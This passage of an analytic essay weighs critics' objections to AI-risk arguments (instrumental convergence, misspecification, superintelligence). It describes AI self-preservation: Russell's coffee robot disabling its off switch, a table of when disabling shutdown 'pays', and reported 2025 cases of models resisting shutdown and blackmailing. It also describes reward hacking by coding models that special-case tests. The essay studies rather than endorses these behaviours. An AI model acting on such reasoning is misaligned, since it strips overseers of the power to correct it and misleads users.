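Russell's comment on the same discussion, "Of Myths and Moonshine", was more careful. He complained that many contributors were answering poor arguments about spontaneous evil intent and ignoring better ones by Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He thought the danger came from two problems in combination. The goal that designers give a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define, and a sufficiently capable machine will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". He added that when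 a goal mentions only some features of the world, a system optimising for it will often push the others to extremes. He did not think this proved that AI would end the world, only that the possibility was more than infinitesimal.

Pinker eventually addressed the argument from self-preservation. In the conversation with Russell, he called it "fallacious" and offered two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings an enemy because evolution programmed it to serve the colony's survival rather than its own.

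Neither example counts against Convergence. An iPhone doesn't plan, so the thesis doesn't apply to it. The bee gives up its life when its death serves the colony better, as one would expect of an agent for which survival was only a means to something else. Pinker was attacking a claim Bostrom never made, that every intelligent system must preserve itself "at all costs".

Pinker made a better point when he said of a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down, "We wouldn't buy one." Customers do reject products that resist them, so companies have a reason to build obedient ones. But a machine that resisted only once it was strong enough to succeed would lose no sales before then, so Pinker's argument also needs an answer to the problem described under "Late detection."

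Pinker's account of evolution also helps Bostrom a little. Natural selection favoured dominance in some primates because it helped them win food and mates, so dominance was a means to other ends, much as Convergence would suggest. However, selection pushed every other animal towards reproduction too, and many do not try to dominate others.

### LeCun and Zador against Russell and Bengio

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, also drew on other animals in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has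 more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, do not need a survival instinct.

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and a reader preserved the argument that followed as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would have acted, even though Russell gave it no hatred or survival instinct. He had made the same point in an earlier Scientific American article, where he called self-preservation "a logical consequence" of having a purpose.

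LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world", where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He said that nobody builds cars without brakes, and that a robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering its coffee. If something did go wrong, he said, people could attack the machine physically or send a specialised machine against it. He also thought that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans seek dominance?

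Zador questioned whether attacking the human was the robot's best plan. He argued that humans might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have many gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in his model, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

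Zador and LeCun's essay argued that machines without a survival instinct would have no urge to protect themselves at our expense. Russell's model refutes this inference, because the coffee robot protects itself without such an instinct. By the end of the debate, LeCun was instead arguing that competent engineers would write better objectives, which is a dispute about misspecification.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took a similar view. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can make a machine's values match their own. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not. He was also less confident than LeCun that people would have time to correct mistakes, since mistakes become more harmful as AI systems become more powerful.

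LeCun thought that he and Russell might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. He expected objectives to be easier to change in machines than in people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. But if Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is true, a machine has a reason to prevent that change, so LeCun needed to argue that it wouldn't or couldn't do so.

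Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, later warned that the debate might confuse newcomers. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best option, or that a machine learns to seek power.

### The arithmetic of an off switch

Russell's result depends on the agent losing less by disabling its off switch than it expects to lose by leaving the switch alone. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 1 and failing at 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first, and otherwise it will finish. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, but we subtract c for everything about disabling the switch that the agent would rather avoid, which leaves 1 − c. The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever c is less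 than 0.1.

Russell's robot loses no reward by pressing its button, so even a tiny chance of shutdown is enough to make it press. If pressing the button reduced its reward, Russell's "however small" would no longer be true. With a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, the robot would leave the human alone unless the reduction was less than a millionth of the value of the coffee.

| Change to the example | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Disabling pays when |
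|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1 − c | c is below 0.1 |
| Trying to disable it brings on a shutdown with probability q | 0.9 | 1 − q | q is below 0.1 |
| The agent has finished, and knows it | 1 | 1 − c | never, if there is any cost |
| The goal includes a penalty L for disabling it | 0.9 | 1 − L | L is below 0.1 |
| The agent values a shutdown at s | 0.9 + 0.1s | 1 − c | c is below 0.1 × (1 − s) |
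| People use the switch only when finishing would do harm worth −1 | 0.9 | 0.8 − c | never |

Zador's point about retaliation concerns q, the chance that the robot's attempt to disable the switch fails. If q is 50%, the robot will leave the switch alone, because its chance of success is 0.5, compared with 0.9 if it does nothing. But q depends on the robot's abilities. If the robot becomes capable enough to bring q down to 5%, disabling the switch becomes the better choice, even though its goal hasn't changed. This is a simple version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it means that the threat of retaliation protects people only while they are still able to carry it out.

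LeCun was right that a robot has nothing left to protect once it has delivered the coffee. But a robot that is only 99% sure it has delivered the coffee has a slight reason to stay on and check, as Bostrom argued about an AI making a finite number of paperclips. A modest drawback to staying on would outweigh that reason. Many useful goals also have no end, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example from one participant in the Facebook debate.

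Penalties work too, if they are large enough and cover every way the agent could avoid being switched off. A task worth 1,000 instead of 1 would need a penalty above 100. A penalty for cutting the wire to the switch would not stop the agent from persuading the operator not to press it. Russell thought that designers would always leave something out.

Engineers could instead make the agent value a shutdown (s) as highly as success (1). It would then have no reason to give up anything to stay on. If s were above 1, it would rather be off than do the job, and might arrange to be switched off. The engineers would have to get s about right, and keep it right as the value of the task changed.

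Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposed making machines uncertain about what people want. The last row of the table shows why this could help. The agent gives finishing a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1, and it expects people to switch it off in the bad case. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 0.9. Disabling it would mean finishing in both cases, which is worth only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, minus any loss from the disabling itself. But this depends on people using the switch sensibly. If they pressed it at random a tenth of the time, leaving it alone would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and disabling it would be the better choice again if the loss were below 0.08.

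The original result requires an agent that chooses by expected value, gains nothing from being off, learns nothing from people's wish to switch it off, and can reliably stop them with little loss of value. It doesn't require a wish to dominate. Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable its safeguards, and the calculation gives a reason, but only for machines that meet these conditions. It also doesn't show that the machine would kill anyone, since it would choose whichever method of stopping people lost the least value.

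### Philosophers against Convergence

Pinker and LeCun mostly didn't argue against Convergence directly, but several philosophers have since done so. Bostrom infers that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

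Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He could use the money from robbing a bank, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Bostrom's conclusion requires agents that do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such agents to countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

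One could reply that almost anything a superintelligence did would have only small downsides for it. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. Orthogonality should make us wary of such assumptions. Gallow's answer is only half convincing. An agent's desires do determine whether it minds spending an hour on something, but a more capable agent's plans would still fail less often.

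Gallow then tests Convergence mathematically by asking what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would probably choose if we knew nothing about its desires. He uses a number to represent how much Sia would like each complete way the world could go. He assumes that we expect the same number on average for every world, that higher and lower numbers are equally likely, and that knowing one world's number doesn't help us predict another's.

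In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of desires that favours one option, there is a mirror image that favours the other. So if the choice is between surviving and dying, we should give even odds. With three or more options, and somewhat stronger assumptions about her random desires, Sia is biased towards options whose results are more predictable. The value of an option that might lead to many different worlds is an average over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An option that leads to one particular world is more likely to be the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, the probabilities that she chooses each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

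When Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that leave her more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. A "bias" here means only that Sia is more likely to choose an option than if she picked at random. He concludes that these results support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

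The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that Sia's desires are random. Under that assumption, she is as likely to prefer being off as to prefer running. But engineers train machines to do things, and a machine usually has to be running to do them, which is why the off-switch calculation gives a definite answer where Gallow gets even odds. Gallow recognises that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to perform it, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. In an online discussion of a draft, he said that critics should object to his probability distribution over desires, and asked which distribution he should use instead. That is a fair challenge, because anyone who appeals to training is no longer arguing from ignorance about a machine's goals and needs some evidence about the goals that training produces.

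*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the issue by treating the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It derives the direction of the incentive to resist from assumptions about persistence, without assuming a distribution over goals. It concedes that the size of the incentive remains open, but Thorstad's objection depends on the size, because an agent with a very slight reason to resist may have much better reasons not to.

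Other researchers have tried to prove that machines would seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, who showed, roughly, that keeping more options open is best for most goals. In a simplified example, an agent that stays on can settle in any of three final states, while an agent that shuts down has only one. Staying on is best in three-quarters of the possible ways to arrange the rewards among the four states. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjecture that they would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

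Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, say ten, that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep in slightly different ways. Ten of the thirteen final states are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if agents would see that counting sheep in ten ways is hardly better than counting them in one, then we can't predict their choices from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown fails too. Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, so we can learn little about how it will behave from shuffled versions of those goals.

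These are good objections to counting possible goals, but they are much weaker against Russell's coffee robot example, because Russell specified the robot's goal and worked out what followed from it.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Promoting a goal can't just mean making success more likely than doing nothing would, because doing nothing can itself promote a goal. If Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing, then doing nothing promotes his goal, though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Bostrom's claim that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal is therefore incomplete until he names the alternative. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding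 resources might serve this goal better than sitting still, but much worse than going to the shop.

Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports Bostrom's argument, so without a better account, arguments from Convergence should not scare us. This goes too far, because a defender of Bostrom can often specify the alternative to which an action is being compared. The off-switch calculation, for example, compares disabling the switch with leaving it alone. For a goal with no natural end, such as computing digits of pi, gathering more hardware could also beat computing on what one already has. Sharadin does show that the argument needs such a comparison for each kind of goal and situation, which Bostrom's general statement doesn't provide.

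*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes goal preservation, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's results support. It argues that an agent is not irrational for abandoning its goal, because once the goal is gone, the agent is no longer failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about the agent after the change. But the agent has to decide whether to allow the change while it still has the goal and can foresee that it will do less to achieve it afterwards.

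*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that Convergence contains some truth but has limited use for prediction, except perhaps for agents close to absolute power. This fits the off-switch calculation, which depends mostly on the effort and risk of resisting, both of which should fall as an agent gains power. It is also why Bostrom needs Advantage as well as Convergence.

### Shutdown and real models

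In 2025 evaluators reported that, in staged situations, some leading models had interfered with attempts to shut them down and some had resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Models differed greatly in how often they did this. Nobody had deliberately given them a wish to dominate, so this behavior counts against Pinker's suggestion that a machine without one would have no reason to disable its safeguards. The results are weaker evidence for Bostrom's explanation, because the models learned from human writing and may have picked up from it some of the motives that Pinker attributes to evolution. Thorstad wrote in 2026 that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires.

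## Whether a superintelligence would misunderstand its instructions

Pinker has a separate objection to stories in which a machine harms people by carrying out an order. He made it in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI edited by Brockman. He lists several of these stories, including the paperclip maximiser. In another, an AI with the goal of keeping the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. He also describes an AI that is asked to maximise happiness and puts everyone on a dopamine drip or, if it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

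Pinker calls the stories "self-refuting". He argues that they assume designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the machine can figure out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". How well designers would test such a machine depends on engineering practice, not on what the machine understands.

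Pinker argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is "not an add-on to intelligence that ..." but intelligence itself, and that the same is true of working out what a speaker means in context. A stronger version of this argument is that a machine able to overpower humanity would have to predict what people will do, and probably persuade or deceive many of them, so it would need to understand what they say. It would be very strange if such a machine misunderstood its own instructions.

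This objection works against one popular version of the worry. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine reported that researchers see an existential risk in machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do". If that were the only danger, it would shrink as machines became more intelligent and would be smallest with a superintelligence.

### Understanding a request and wanting to fulfil it

Bostrom had already answered this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the machine knows what its programmers meant but has a different final goal. He describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to find a utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number) that corresponds to happiness, and the machine then ranks outcomes by that rule. If the machine later learns that the programmer meant something else, that knowledge doesn't change the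 rule.

People are often in the same position. A tax adviser may know exactly what legislators wanted to tax and use that knowledge to help a client avoid paying.

Pinker's word "asked" obscures the difference between making a request of a person and specifying a machine's goals. When we ask a colleague to cheer everyone up, we rely on their existing wish to help, and our words only have to indicate which favour we want. Bostrom's programmer cannot rely on such a wish, because the machine has no goals except those its utility function specifies. If engineers could first build a machine with the goal of doing what people mean, Pinker would be right that greater intelligence would make it better at this, but according to Bostrom, building that machine is the hard part.

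The dam example shows that understanding what people want may do little to prevent harm. Suppose the controller loses one point for every hour the water is too high, and a storm is coming. If it opens the gates fully, the water stays at the right level and the town downstream floods. If it opens them halfway, the town stays dry but the water is too high for five hours. The controller foresees all of this, including its operators' horror at a flood. But flooding the town scores 0 and sparing it scores −5, so it floods the town. The operators' horror affects its choice only if they might interfere, for example by closing the gates.

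Pinker would say that a sensible controller also has the goal of not drowning people. Suppose it does, and 200 houses would flood. If the penalty is 0.1 points per house, the controller would lose 20 points by flooding the town, so it opens the gates halfway. If the penalty is 0.01 points, it would lose only 2, so it floods the town. In both cases it chooses the action that best satisfies its conflicting goals, which is Pinker's test of intelligence. But intelligence in this sense doesn't determine how much a house should count. Pinker says that goals are extraneous to intelligence, and how much each goal counts is part of the goals.

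Still, real dams have limits on how much water operators may release, so engineers have already thought of this case. They might not think of every case that matters for a far more powerful machine.

### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker and Russell argued about this question in a June 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute. Pinker said that even the stupid artefacts people live with have more than one goal. Engineers don't just make a car go from A to B as fast as possible, but also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

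Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". However many goals a machine has, together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether people would rank the futures the same way. He expected a list of a thousand goals to leave out a million others that nobody had thought of. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is debating whether to change it. But many people would be upset if a machine made it orange with pink stripes.

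Pinker's car example also supports Russell. Carmakers sold cars for decades before catalytic converters became common in the 1970s, when governments began to limit exhaust fumes. Clean air was not a design goal until the harm was obvious. The example still supports Pinker, because people noticed the omission and corrected it.

Pinker conceded that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, and said that perhaps he had overestimated the common sense of the AI community. He thought Russell had an excellent argument against giving an all-powerful machine the sole goal of maximising human happiness, but he doubted that AI researchers needed to hear it. Russell conceded that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He also admitted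 that his own proposal, a machine uncertain about what people want, could go wrong. Because human preferences can change, such a machine might alter them, and he didn't know which alterations would be acceptable.

The disagreement persisted partly because the two sides used the word "intelligent" differently. Pinker said that a super-optimiser pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell thought Pinker was using the word to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish, which would make a superintelligence safe by definition. Bostrom could then drop the word and ask whether engineers might build a very powerful optimiser that isn't "intelligent" in Pinker's sense. If Pinker replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build one, his argument would be about the engineers rather than the machine.

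Russell recounted that LeCun had told him only a very foolish person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it around the world. Russell asked whether he meant an objective like maximising clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he answered, "because it was the incorrect objective."

The social media example is good evidence that clever people deploy bad objectives. But the harm did not come from misreading an instruction, since the algorithms that choose what people see don't know, as Russell put it, that human beings exist. Facebook did, however, replace the objective, and the algorithm did nothing to stop it.

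### Would a wiser machine change its goals?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more careful argument than Pinker's in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They ask why a machine that understood so much would fail to see that its goal was not worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and Orthogonality. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control needs *general* intelligence, like human intelligence but greater, while Orthogonality needs *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. On their reading, the argument is invalid even if both premises are true, because it uses one word in two senses.

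Bostrom's writing gives some support for this. His definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, presumably including ethics. But when he states the orthogonality thesis, he takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning".

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to think it a waste of a life. Orthogonality would therefore need substantial new arguments.

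If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how the machine becomes dangerous. Programs already play Go and chess far better than people, but they take nothing beyond the board into account. To threaten anyone, such a program would have to consider factors outside the game, such as how its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology affect its chances. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could think like the general would not go on to question its goals.

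Müller and Cannon give the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they seem to suppose that it could never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first two thoughts but not the last two.

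The best short reply came from the online thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, where Müller and Cannon invited criticism. They wrote that they interpreted Orthogonality to mean that a machine *cannot consider* whether a world with much pleasure is better than one with much pain. A commenter answered that agents can consider whatever propositions they like, "but that doesn't mean they'll be moved by them". This seems right, because Bostrom's thesis is about how intelligence combines with final goals, and it does not rule out a machine having excellent beliefs about ethics. Another participant, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that AlphaGo+++ could work out that stabbing people is wrong, and asked how this would make it behave differently.

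The line is also less arbitrary than it looks. AlphaGo+++ has a reason to think about electricity only because doing so helps it win, and that reason doesn't lead it to give up winning. Similarly, the general in Müller and Cannon's example gives up a battle to win the war.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes how a paperclip maximiser might reflect on its goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard for comparing goals. Its present standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing goals is usually a mistake. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine promises to maintain a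 heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser then rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. So a machine could reflect on its final goal, and even revise it, using only instrumental intelligence.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind.

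Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon could still be right if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that there is an objectively true morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that anyone who knew it would act on it. Even then, humanity might not survive. If the true morality required only maximising pleasure, the machine might use the matter in human bodies for something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström concludes that the argument for existential risk survives because we can't be certain that all three claims are true, so the risk is above zero. That is a very low standard, although his own estimate of the risk from AI over the next hundred years was around 10%.

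Bostrom had prepared a reply in 2012, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Similarly, a machine might be excellent at getting paperclips even if it lacked whatever part of reason would make it give them up.

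This also answers the charge that the argument is invalid. Both premises can be about instrumental intelligence, as long as the machine has enough of it in enough areas, such as engineering, strategy and persuasion, to escape human control. It doesn't also need to be willing to reconsider its goals.

Müller and Cannon make a stronger point when they observe that people revise their goals. A machine might be more like a person than like a paperclip maximiser, and a commenter in the thread noted that arguments for AI risk often seem to apply only to agents with explicit, stable utility functions. Deutsch goes further and denies that a creative mind would have fixed goals at all. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly objects that people defend Orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then use it as though hostile AI were likely. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies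 on Orthogonality alone. Bostrom also relies on Misspecification, which Müller and Cannon leave out of their reconstruction, and it is the premise most affected by how engineers now build AI.

### Goals learned from examples

Bostrom's answer to Pinker works best if programmers have to write down the goal before the machine can understand them. In that case, by the time the machine understands them, it already has a goal and a reason to keep it. But engineers mostly no longer build AI this way. They train a model on a huge amount of text, from which it learns what people mean, and then train it further to behave as they want. Could engineers use the model's understanding to give it a good goal?

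A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested telling a machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that if the machine can't understand "without killing", there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips". In 2014 Bostrom's defenders could reasonably reply that a programmer might be able to define a paperclip by its shape but have no idea how to define the world going on as usual. That reply is much weaker for a language model, which learns both phrases in the same way.

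Matthew Barnett developed this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He observed that GPT-4 generally did what he intended, even when that differed from what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI had called a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

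People at MIRI replied that they had always expected machines to understand human values, and that the hard part was making machines care about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, added a note to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that the essay had claimed otherwise. He said the essay was about how complex human values are, which matters because one would have to get a machine to *want* something that complex.

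Barnett accepts that MIRI never thought machines would fail to understand. But he says it also expected trouble producing a usable standard for telling good outcomes from bad ones, a task that falls between getting a machine to understand and getting it to care. Engineers could ask a model like GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He quotes someone on MIRI's side admitting that they hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett seems right that such models make Misspecification less daunting than it was in 2014. But he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and a standard that works for everyday questions might fail when a superintelligence searches for outcomes that score well on it.

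*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* discusses an objection much like Pinker's by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. If a machine might suddenly become far more capable during training, engineers would have to choose its goals before it understood anything, and Mitchell's objection would fail. But deep networks below human level don't seem to improve so unpredictably, so engineers may be able to pause a machine's training partway and use what it has learned to specify its goals. On this view, Pinker's objection is stronger if AI improves gradually.

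This helps Pinker's objection most in his example of the galaxy of smiley faces. A machine trained only on pictures of smiling people could not tell whether "happiness" meant the feeling or the shape of the mouth, since both fit every picture. A model trained on millions of written descriptions of happiness has plenty of evidence that people sometimes smile when they are miserable. If engineers can make the model's goal depend on its concept of happiness, making smiley faces would not achieve that goal.

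But they have to do this through training, which rewards whatever gets good marks. Suppose graders mark 1,000 answers and make mistakes on 20 of them. A model that always answers correctly gets 980 marks, while one that always gives the answer the graders will accept gets all 1,000. Training will therefore tend to favour the second model, if it can predict the graders' mistakes. Predicting them requires understanding people very well, so in this case the ability that Pinker relies on makes the problem worse.

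### Models that game their grading

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. The Quanta column describes a programmer who wanted a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, and connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions with the front bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backwards. It had no representation of what the programmer wanted, so Pinker could reasonably say that a more intelligent machine would have done better.

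He can't say this so easily about recent language models, which are much better than GPT-4 and usually interpret requests as the user intended. Coding models sometimes game the tests that check their work. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts lists of names might identify the lists used in the tests and write code that returns the right answer only for those. The program would pass every test but be useless to the person who wanted it. A model rewarded for this in training might also game other tasks.

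Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for this trick, because it takes some skill to work out what the tests check, and nobody who asks for a sorting program wants one that sorts only five lists. A defender of Pinker might say that the model is reading the situation intelligently, since passing the tests may be the task if nobody checks anything else. That could be true when the request is ambiguous, but not when the model would describe the user's wishes correctly if asked.

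This kind of cheating only partly supports Bostrom's case. His machine pursues a fixed final goal and would cheat whenever cheating served that goal. A model that games some tests but does other work honestly may have picked up a bad habit in training, without having high scores or anything else as a final goal. The cheating does show that a model can understand its task and still not do it honestly, which is the part of Bostrom's answer that Pinker needs to refute.

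Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks this kind of failure could end in catastrophe. In his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that training is good at producing systems that achieve what people can measure, which may differ from what they want. It is easier to measure a fall in reported crimes, for example, than whether anyone has prevented crime. He feared that as such systems ran more of society, people would gradually lose the ability to steer it. In this version of Misspecification, nobody writes down a foolish goal and the machine doesn't misunderstand anything. Coding models that game their tests make the mechanism more credible, but a model that cheats on a task is still far from one that could take over.

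## Whether a machine could far outthink people, and how fast

Pinker and Deutsch deny that a machine could stand as far above people as people stand above other animals, but for opposite reasons. Pinker thinks that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, so exceeding it has no clear meaning. Deutsch thinks that people are already fully general, so a machine could not be more general than they are. Either view, if correct, would undermine Bostrom's Possibility premise. Other critics accept that machines might surpass people but deny that they would do it quickly, an objection that matters more to his Advantage premise.

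### Intelligence as a set of gadgets

In his 2019 chapter, Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. Computers have others, including some for problems people can't solve, such as simulating the climate. Because these problems require different kinds of knowledge, he thinks it makes no sense to ask when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence". He suspects that people who ask are picturing Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the whole future.

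Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, had made a similar complaint in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He objected to charts that place animals, people and machines along one line, as if intelligence, like loudness, could be measured on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, but nobody can say whether this ranks it above or below a parrot. Kelly also thinks that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

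Bostrom's definition withstands most of this because it doesn't require measuring intelligence on a single scale. It requires a machine to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. If a machine easily beat the best human experts in all of twenty domains, we could call it more capable without adding up the scores or deciding how much each domain is worth.

The gadget view makes it less obvious that one system would outperform people at everything. But Pinker gives no reason why engineers couldn't keep adding gadgets, and a thousand specialist modules under one controller would still be one system. The danger also doesn't depend on a machine being better at everything. One that far surpassed people at engineering, strategy and persuasion would be alarming even if it was bad at raising children.

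Pinker supported his view by calling each AI system of the time an "idiot savant" that could hardly move beyond the problems its makers had set it up to solve. That was reasonable in 2019, but it no longer describes the leading models, which write software, translate and answer questions about most academic subjects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, discusses a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. A defender of Pinker could say that such a model is a very large box of gadgets, but if that is right, a system made of gadgets need not be narrow.

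In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

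Yudkowsky's answer uses predictions about a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal if the coin has that bias and poor otherwise. Laplace's rule learns from earlier flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also does well on coins with other biases. A person is more general still. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person will notice, while Laplace's rule will keep giving heads a chance of about one in three.

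Averaged over every possible sequence, most of which have no pattern, none of these predictors would do better than guessing. But the real world is full of patterns, and some predictors cope with many more real situations than others. People are more general than octopuses, so the theorem can't rule out a machine that is more general than people.

### Deutsch on universal computers

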